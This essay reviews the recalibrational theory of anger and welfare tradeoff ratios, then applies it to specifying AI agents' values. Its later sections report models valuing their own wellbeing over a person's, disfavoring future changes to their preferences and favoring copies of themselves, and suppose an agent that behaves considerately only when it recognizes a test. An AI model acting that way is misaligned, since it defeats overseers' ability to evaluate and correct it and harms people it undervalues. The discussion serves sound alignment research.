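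An offender can also dispute the evidence. If anger depends on the cost, the benefit and the offender's knowledge, it should help to argue "it didn't cost you much", "I really needed it" or "I didn't know it was yours". Some arguments could both reduce and increase anger. An unfaithful husband who tells his wife that the other woman was very beautiful claims a large benefit, which should reduce her anger, but also suggests that he might leave her, which should increase it. Sell and colleagues think this example is a serious problem for theories that treat anger as a learned association with certain information, although they did not test it.

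### The experiments in six cultures

The 2017 paper reports 23 experiments in which people imagined a conflict. In the first set, a classmate pushed in front of them at a pay phone and made them miss their bus. They rated their anger, then learned that the classmate had called to avoid losing a winning lottery ticket, and rated how much their anger had changed. The ticket was worth $1,000 in one version and $5 in the other. The participants were 109 Americans, 322 Australians, 328 Romanians, 106 Indians and 86 Turks. The researchers wrote new stories for 63 Shuar in Ecuador, in which someone borrowed a chainsaw or a cooking pot without asking.

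In the second set, a prankster on a class trip put a slug or a cockroach in the participant's lunch, either knowing or not knowing whose lunch it was. In the other two sets, people rated statements, either as offenders choosing what to say or as victims judging what would make them more or less angry. One Shuar story was about a dog that attacked a neighbor's chickens. The owner could say that the dog had killed one chicken or ten, and that he had untied it because he needed the rope for his hammock or because a jaguar was near his house.

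The table gives the effect sizes for the six predictions (Cohen's d, the difference in standard deviations).

| Prediction | US | Australia | Romania | India | Turkey | Shuar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victims are angrier at a larger cost (statements) | 6.9 | 6.1 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 4.4 | 2.1 |
| Victims are angrier at a smaller benefit (phone, chainsaw or pot) | 1.2 | 0.82 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.52 | Women 0.98; men not significant |
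| Victims are angrier when singled out (prank) | 2.6 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 0.63 | 1.5 | Not tested |
| Offenders argue that the cost was small | 6.9 | 5.1 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| Offenders argue that the benefit was large | 6.9 | 8.0 | 4.1 | 2.1 | 5.5 | 1.0 |
| Offenders argue that they didn't know the victim | 5.5 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 | No data | Not tested |

The very large effect sizes come from the rated statements, and they look inflated. Shuar offenders preferred small-cost arguments to large-cost ones by an average of 1.20 points, with a standard deviation of 1.07. That is 1.1 standard deviations, but the published figure is 2.3. This matches a formula for comparing two separate groups, which roughly doubles the result when the same people rate both statements. Participants also saw each statement alongside its opposite, which Sell and colleagues acknowledge may have exaggerated the differences.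 The phone and prank experiments are better evidence because each person saw only one version. Their effects are smaller, but nearly all are moderate or large.

The exception is the Shuar men, who were about equally angry whether the borrower had used the chainsaw to cut firewood or to free the truck that was taking him home (p = 0.67). Sell and colleagues suggest that they themselves underestimated the value of firewood to people who cook with it. They add that the men who heard about the firewood became significantly less angry, but there were only 13 of these men and p was 0.06. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers thought of it after seeing the result and did not interview the men to check.

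In *Comparing predictions of anger in conflict situations*, Righi and Silva Júnior (2025) independently repeated the study in Brazil, giving translated versions of the stories to 225 people, three quarters of them women. When the classmate had saved 5,000 reais, anger fell by 0.86 points on a scale from −3 to 3, compared with 0.04 when he had saved 5 reais (d = 0.55). Anger rose by 1.67 points when the prankster had singled out the participant and fell by 0.09 when he hadn't (d = 1.37). The arguments participants preferred also matched the predictions. This is good evidence that the results are not specific to one research team, but the replication shares any weaknesses in the original stories.

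Righi and Silva Júnior also tested whether narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy predict anger, but none of their specific predictions held. The only interaction they found was that being singled out increased anger more in people who scored higher on narcissism. This fits the recalibrational theory, since narcissists feel entitled to better treatment, but the researchers had predicted something else, and a reviewer pointed out the fit afterwards. Narcissism had no such effect in the phone story, where entitlement should also matter.

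### Rival explanations

Sell and colleagues present the results as evidence against equity theory, which explains anger as a response to unequal outcomes. If an offender gains 5 and the victim loses 5, the gap between them grows by 10. If the offender gains only 2 from the same loss, the gap grows by 7. Equity theory should therefore predict more anger when the offender gains more, but participants reported less.

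An equity theorist could reply that the lottery ticket already belonged to the classmate. If he had waited his turn, he would have lost $1,000 and the participant would have lost nothing. By pushing in, he lost nothing and the participant lost some time, which is arguably the more equal outcome. The ultimatum game provides a stronger reply. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. *Explaining the sex difference in depression with a unified bargaining model* notes that low offers in this game provoke anger. Yet each extra dollar the proposer keeps costs the other player one dollar, so even the lowest offer shows only that the proposer's WTR is below 1. Students' average WTRs were below 1 even toward friends, so nobody should expect a WTR of 1 from a stranger. Tooby's group could answer that people compare an offer with what proposers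 usually give, and take a low one as a sign of an unusually low WTR. But then the theory needs a norm of fair division to explain the anger. Sell and colleagues accept that equity has some role and claim only that it cannot explain anger at single acts of harm.

Sell and colleagues also argue against social constructivism, the view that culture produces the main features of anger. If this view were right, they argue, anger should vary more between societies than they found. They also point out that courts and the public tend to punish offenders more severely for choosing victims at random, whereas victims in the experiments were less angry when the prankster had not chosen them. They argue that if people learned anger from social norms, victims' anger should follow the same pattern as punishment.

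A constructivist could reply that every society has to distinguish good excuses from bad ones, and that many could have arrived at the same distinctions without an evolved program for anger. The comparison with crime is also doubtful. People may fear a random attacker because anyone could be next, but a slug in a lunchbox would cause little of that fear. The prank is also more humiliating if the prankster targeted you, so being singled out may increase the harm as well as reveal a low WTR.

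A simpler theory is that people get angry at harm done without a good enough reason. This would explain both the phone experiment and the offenders' arguments, and it fits what some of the Brazilian participants wrote in explaining their answers. One said it wasn't worth making someone miss a bus for a 5-real ticket. The recalibrational theory differs in claiming that people compare the WTR an act implies with the WTR they expect from that offender. Suppose someone expects 0.6 from a friend and 0.3 from a stranger, and the offender gains 45 by imposing a cost of 100. The act implies a WTR of at most 0.45, so it should cause anger if the friend did it but not if the stranger did. An experiment could test this by varying the relationship and keeping the act the same, but the phone and prank experiments varied only the benefit and the offender's knowledge.

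All of this evidence concerns what people say they would feel. Real anger might follow the same pattern, or it might begin before the victim has worked out what the offender gained. The ultimatum game provides some evidence from actual behavior, since players give up real money to reject low offers. But if these rejections are taken as an example of anger, they support equity theory at least as well as the bargaining theory.

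### Are stronger people angrier?

The theory also predicts, less obviously, that people with more bargaining power will get angry more easily. For physical strength, the prediction comes from the asymmetric war of attrition. If force is all that matters, a man should expect a WTR of 1 from an equally strong rival and 2 from one who would be injured twice as fast. Suppose the rival takes something, gaining 3 while the man loses 2. The act implies a WTR of at most 1.5, which would satisfy an equally strong man, who expects 1, but not the stronger man, who expects 2.

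The theory explains strong men's extra anger only if other people defer to them less than these men expect. That could happen in modern life, because police and courts give people less reason to defer to physical strength, while strong men's expectations, according to the theory, still reflect ancestral conditions.

Sell, Tooby and Cosmides (2009), in *Formidability and the logic of human anger*, tested eleven predictions from the theory on American college students. They measured strength partly with weight machines and asked women to rate their own attractiveness, assuming that attractive people have more to offer or withhold. Men with more upper-body strength reported getting angry more easily, feeling entitled to better treatment, winning more conflicts and having been in more fights. Women who considered themselves more attractive gave similar answers, except about fighting. Women's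 strength made no significant difference.

Stronger men also favored greater use of military force. Sell notes in UC Santa Barbara's *UCSB Study Links Strength and Beauty to Anger, Pro-War Attitudes* that strong men could have learned from experience that force works in personal disputes. But an American's strength has no effect on the American military's success, so Tooby and Cosmides argue that the attitude reflects a mind adapted to small groups, where one man's strength could decide a fight. Alternatively, men who admire toughness may be more likely both to lift weights and to support wars. This could also explain a later finding by Sell, Hone and Pound (2012), in *The Importance of Physical Strength to Human Males*, that action stars believe in the usefulness of war more than other Hollywood actors do.

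Fighting depends more on the arms and chest than on the legs, so Sell and colleagues reanalyzed the 2009 data to separate chest strength from leg strength. The standardized coefficient for predicting anger was 0.33 for chest strength and 0.02 for leg strength. They interpreted this as evidence that only the kind of strength useful in combat matters. However, the chest result was not significant (p = 0.08), and they did not report a test of whether the two coefficients differed.

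Later attempts to find these links have had mixed results:

- Price, Dunn and colleagues (2012), in *Anthropometric correlates of human anger*, measured bodies with a three-dimensional scanner. Muscular men scored higher on two of three measures of anger, but most of the significant results appeared only after the researchers excluded 27 participants older than typical undergraduates, which left 40 men and 51 women.
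- Tybur, Molho and colleagues (2020), in *Disgust, Anger, and Aggression*, ran a preregistered study of 92 men and 140 women at a Dutch university. Neither measured strength nor other people's ratings of attractiveness predicted how angry participants felt about a man flicking cigarette ash onto a pile of jackets.
- Von Borell and colleagues (2019), whom Tybur and colleagues cite, found no link between formidability and proneness to anger in Scottish and German samples.
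- Among Aka hunter-gatherers in the Central African Republic, people with greater upper-body strength had a reputation for more anger among their peers. This avoids the problem of self-report, but the link held for both sexes, whereas the 2009 study found it mainly in men.

The Dutch study's failure is not decisive, because with 92 men it would often have missed a correlation weaker than about 0.3 among men alone. The study also supports another part of the theory, since participants were angrier when the damaged jacket was their own, and anger went with a wish to confront the man directly. Still, the link between strength and anger is much less well supported than the effects of cost, benefit and intention.

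The evidence on attractiveness is weaker still. Price and colleagues found that women's anger was related to how attractive they thought they were, but not to most measurements of their bodies. Tooby's group could reply that anger should depend on a person's own estimate of their bargaining power. But confidence could explain both why some women rate themselves as attractive and why they feel free to express anger. To rule this out, researchers would need to show that women's estimates depend on how other people actually respond to them.

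### Does anger raise the other person's WTR?

The theory's central claim is that anger changes how the offender weighs the angry person's welfare. None of the 23 experiments measured this change. Researchers could measure it by having people divide money with a partner before and after the partner complained angrily about an earlier choice. Some of the choices would need to be hidden from the partner, because a threat might raise only the monitored WTR. The offender might then treat the angry person better when observed without caring more about them.

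Tooby's group has extended the idea to other emotions. They propose that gratitude raises a person's WTR toward someone who has treated them unexpectedly well, and that guilt raises it toward someone they have harmed. These two claims should be easier to test, because the person who feels the emotion is also the one whose WTR should change. The experiments in which a partner's sacrifices raised students' WTRs fit this account of gratitude, but they don't show that the feeling caused the increase. The group thinks shame limits how far other people's WTRs fall when they learn something discreditable about the person who feels it. Sell and colleagues cite research showing that the intensity of shame closely matches how negatively an audience reacts.

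## What does the theory offer to people who specify the values of AI agents?

Tooby gave his view of AI in two short essays for *Edge*, a website that published scientists' and writers' answers to an annual question. In *The Great Pivot* (2009), he predicted that all-purpose AI would remain elusive for the foreseeable future, because researchers were looking for methods of reasoning that work on any subject. He thought human intelligence consists of many specialized programs, each with shortcuts that work only in its own domain. One of his examples, that a baby nursed by your mother is your sibling, is close to the maternal cue. He recommended building many narrow programs and connecting them. He also gave AI developers a reason to study psychology. An AI would need accurate models of the programs in human minds to understand what people mean by a question or want when they make a request.

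In *The Iron Law Of Intelligence* (2015), Tooby argued that a program that makes a mind better at one thing makes it worse at others, so no master algorithm for general intelligence could exist, and more computing power would not produce one. He wrote that animals are "motivated intelligences capable of taking action" but that AIs were not, because their motives were trivial and unconnected to any broad picture of the world, and they could take only a few kinds of action, such as running a refinery. He thought that giving AIs desires and the power to act "would be insane", since people already struggle with one another's conflicting demands. He thought the foreseeable danger came from people bent on dominance who used technology to win conflicts.

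The forecasts about general intelligence have failed. Language models are not built for a single domain, and according to *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), they now direct other models, run experiments on them and review their work. Tooby could have replied that a trained model may contain many specialized circuits. But he expected that developers would first have to work out the principles of each domain, and they did not have to.

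AI developers have built something close to the agents Tooby warned against. Language model agents have a broad picture of the world and can take many kinds of action. Whether they have motives in Tooby's sense is less clear, but their choices can still favor one party over another. Understanding what people want does not determine whom they favor, because an agent can know what someone wants and give it no weight.

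### Measuring and setting a model's generosity

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, looked for the internal activity behind generous choices in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. They used the dictator game, in which the model receives 100 units of money and decides how much to give an anonymous stranger. It gave 46.4% on average, compared with about 28% for people. It gave 49.1% when the prompt described it as a "generous" decision maker and 22.1% when the prompt said "selfish" instead.

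They then used sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into simpler components called features, and selected the 2,048 features that differed most between the two prompts. About 330 of these were most active on tasks that require step-by-step reasoning. When the researchers kept the generous prompt but set those features to their values under the selfish one, giving fell by 10.3 percentage points. The same change to an equal number of other features from the set lowered it by 0.6 points.

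The team also combined the differences into a single adjustment, which they added to or subtracted from the model's activity under a neutral prompt. In the trust game, an investor sends money to a partner who may return some of it. Adding the adjustment raised the average investment from 16.4% to 43.2%, and subtracting it lowered the average to 2.8%. The adjustment had almost no effect on three numerical puzzles, so it did not simply push the model toward larger numbers.

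Zhang and colleagues do not use welfare tradeoff ratios (WTRs), and their results suggest that their adjustment toward generosity changed something other than a WTR. In the standard dictator game, the giver loses one unit for each unit the other person gains, so someone following the WTR equation, u = w_self + λ·w_other, would give nothing if λ were below 1 and everything if it were above 1. An almost even split looks more like the result of the dislike of unequal payoffs that Qi and colleagues had to add to the equation. In the ultimatum game, the adjustment also raised the lowest offer the model would accept. The WTR equation doesn't predict this, because rejecting an offer leaves both players with nothing, so anyone with a positive λ should accept any offer. A stronger dislike of inequality would explain both results.

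Researchers can tell a model what its preferences are instead of changing its internal activity. Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) did this with eight models from OpenAI, Meta, Google and Alibaba in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*. In their game, two players take turns with a pot that starts at 40 points and grows by 40 each turn. On their turn, a player can pass or end the game by taking 75% of the pot and leaving the other player 25%. If nobody has taken the pot after six turns, the players get nothing in one version of the game and half each in the other.

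The researchers compared each model's probability of taking the pot with that of human players. Without a profile in the prompt, the average error was 0.32 in the version that ended in nothing and 0.46 in the version that ended in an even split. They then added a profile, made up of a real participant's answers to a test of social value orientation and the resulting score, and told the model to act accordingly. The errors fell to 0.24 and 0.28, and models with more prosocial profiles usually took the pot less often. The match was still poor, and in the version that ended in nothing, tossing a coin at every turn would have matched people's choices more closely than six of the eight models did.

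Saponara and colleagues also gave the test to the models without a profile. The scores showed no relation to how the models played. The scores also changed when the researchers reversed the order of the options, or asked the model to predict what a participant would choose instead of making its own choice. With the options in their usual order, asking for a prediction moved GPT-5.4 from self-interested to prosocial. The team, which cites none of Tooby's work, concludes that a model can act out a stated preference without having a stable one of its own.

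The measure most like a WTR comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes, 20 times for each pair, and used the choices to estimate how much utility each model assigned to each outcome. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, these estimates predicted 92% of a separate set of choices, compared with about 50% for a program that answered at random. To compare different beings, the researchers varied quantities, such as the number of lives in a given country, and fitted the curve

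U_X(N) = a_X·ln(N) + b_X

where N is the quantity of X, and a_X and b_X are constants that fit the model's choices. Two quantities with the same utility give an exchange rate. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They also placed its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, although the same model may deny such rankings when someone asks directly.

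Mazeika and colleagues' framework comes from economics but translates easily into Tooby's terms. The exchange rate between two groups of strangers is the ratio of the model's WTRs toward them, and a model that values its own wellbeing above another person's has a WTR below 1 toward that person. The translation is limited because it is unclear what a year of good health would mean for GPT-4o, and because the exchange rate depends on the quantities unless the two utility curves have the same slope. If the slopes were 1 and 1.5, a rate of ten to one for a single life would become a hundred to one for a hundred lives. Human WTRs raise the same difficulty, since they also seem to change with the stakes.

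The two teams appear to disagree about whether models have stable preferences, but they tested different models on different tasks, so neither result refutes the other. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of two OpenAI models hardly changed with the language, wording or labels of the options. This may be partly because they showed each pair of options in both orders and combined the answers, which cancels any bias toward the first option. A developer who wants to know an agent's weights should probably measure them in the situations where people will use the agent, and vary the presentation.

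### What a specification would have to settle

In the human theory, the "self" in w_self is obvious. For an AI agent, it could be the model, the company that built it or the user. Suppose it is the user, and the agent is negotiating a refund. A misleading argument would gain the user $40 and cost a small seller $100. With a WTR of 0.3 toward the seller, the agent would use the argument (40 − 30 = +10). With a WTR of 0.5, it would not (40 − 50 = −10).

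Many actions affect more than one other party, so the equation needs a term for each:

u = w_user + λ₁·w₁ + λ₂·w₂ + …

If the argument instead cost 1,000 other customers 20 cents each, the total loss would be $200, and even an agent with a WTR of 0.3 toward each of them would refrain. It is therefore important to decide whose welfare the agent should weigh. Animals and future people are obvious candidates, and some agents may already give weight to other AIs. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* describes tests of five models in seven environments, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 generally showed the most consideration for other AIs. It was the most likely to support a subordinate agent that expressed distress, and to give the models in its experiments a way to leave an interaction. Such consideration might help agents cooperate on useful work, but might also make misaligned agents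 more likely to cooperate with one another.

A developer would also have to choose between fixed weights and weights that the agent computes from cues, as Tooby thinks people do. Fixed weights are easier to check, while computed weights can respond to need or past conduct, but people can fake the cues. In the experiments by Sznycer and colleagues, a short passage about an invented partner's illness made students much more generous. Anyone who could write such a passage could manipulate an agent that worked the same way. If the agent's weights also responded to anger, people could get better treatment by showing anger.

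People constantly try to change one another's weights, and in Tooby's theory this is the function of anger. A developer would probably want only certain people to be able to change an agent's weights, but one word in a prompt was enough to halve Llama's giving. It is harder for outsiders to change a model by training it. Mazeika and colleagues trained a Llama model on the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. They also found that larger models tended to rate future reversals of their own preferences less favorably, though this does not show that the models would resist a change.

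Some limits may be impossible to express as weights. With any finite λ, a large enough gain to the user justifies any harm to someone else. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that utilities can express an absolute prohibition only with infinite values. A specification would need separate rules for acts that no benefit could justify.

### Two cautions about copying people

If Tooby's theory is right, people give extra weight to relatives and to those who can harm them. An agent with human WTRs would then have the same partiality, though none of these studies tests this. It might defer to whoever could shut it down and neglect people who had no power over it. Its nearest equivalent of kin would be copies of itself. Mazeika and colleagues come close to measuring partiality toward copies. For outcomes in which an AI is copied, they calculated a score by multiplying the copy's similarity to the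 original by the reproductive benefit, much like the rB in Hamilton's rule. In some models, the correlation between these scores and the model's utilities exceeded 0.5. They took the idea from coauthor Dan Hendrycks's work on selection among AIs.

The other caution, also an inference, comes from the difference between monitored and intrinsic WTRs. An agent with a monitored WTR of 0.6 and an intrinsic WTR of 0.1 would look considerate in every test that it recognized as a test. Developers could compare its choices with and without signs of observation, but the comparison would work only if the agent believed that nobody was watching when those signs were absent. Researchers face the same problem when they promise students privacy. Measuring internal activity might help, but Zhang and colleagues found their features by telling a model to be generous or selfish, so those features may partly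 reflect role-playing.

### Should alignment start from evolved motives?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, thinks an explanation of how the brain produces social motives could help with alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), he divides the brain into a part that learns and a part that supplies innate drives. The drives act much like the reward in reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward. He argues that if someone builds an AI that works like the brain, people will want it to care about their welfare for its own sake, so it would help to know how humans come to care about one another this way.

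Byrnes proposes a "compassion / spite circuit" that makes people want those they like to feel good and those they hate to feel bad. *Social drives 1* describes the circuit's setting for a particular person as an innate "friend (+) vs enemy (–) parameter". This resembles a WTR, which can also be positive or negative. But a WTR weighs payoffs when someone makes a choice, while Byrnes's parameter affects what a person finds rewarding and therefore learns to want. He builds his account from neuroscience and reinforcement learning, not from Tooby's variables. *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* lists "evolved modularity", the family of theories that includes Tooby's, among the unsatisfying explanations of why people are not ruthless.

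Byrnes's own explanation is "Approval Reward". People feel good when someone they are dealing with seems pleased with them, or when they imagine that person would be. They therefore take pride in following rules even when they are alone. Byrnes contrasts this with an owner who secretly presses a reward button whenever he notices his robot following a rule. Byrnes expects the robot to learn to want its owner to see it following rules, which in Tooby's terms would raise only its monitored WTR. He thinks language models show some signs of Approval Reward because they imitate people, but he is unsure whether these signs will last as models grow more powerful. Agents that learn mainly by reinforcement would lack it unless programmers added it, and he says nobody yet knows how to do that.

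Two other arguments draw on evolution but don't depend on a kinship index or a WTR. The first is that evolution offers a precedent for alignment. Genes cannot perceive or plan, yet they build brains that mostly serve their reproduction. They do this through many separate motives, such as hunger, fear and sexual attraction, rather than a general wish to reproduce. Developers might likewise need different safeguards for different situations. But the precedent is not very encouraging, because evolution needed hundreds of millions of years and an enormous number of failures. The second, related proposal is to define "human values" as the preferences that humans evolved to have, which would give AIs a definite subject to study. But evolutionary psychology is far from fully describing those preferences, and some of them, such as a taste for sugar, now harm people.

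The main objection to copying evolved motives is that developers can give an AI better ones. Natural selection would not produce an animal that devoted itself entirely to an unrelated species, because such an animal would leave few descendants. But a developer can train an AI to behave this way by rewarding help to people and giving the AI's own interests no weight. Human motives also include ambition, self-preservation and loyalty to one's own group, which could be dangerous in a powerful agent.

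This is a good reason not to treat human WTRs as a target, but it doesn't show that training will produce the intended weights. Language models learn from human writing and may pick up human partiality from it. Training also rewards the behavior developers can see. Tooby's theory suggests specific things for developers to check, such as whether an agent favors its own copies or people who can threaten it.

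The theory may have a more direct use in modeling the people an agent serves, as Tooby suggested in 2009. Suppose an assistant can move a meeting, which would save its user one hour but take two hours from someone else. The user's gain divided by the other person's loss is 0.5, so the user would favor the move if their WTR toward that person is below 0.5. Californian students had average WTRs of 0.34 toward an acquaintance and 0.62 toward a friend, so a typical student would want the assistant to move a meeting with the acquaintance but not one with the friend. The assistant could estimate these weights from a few earlier choices, as participants did in the experiments by Quillien and colleagues. It would then act on the user's partiality, so its developer would still have to set a minimum weight for people the user does not care about.
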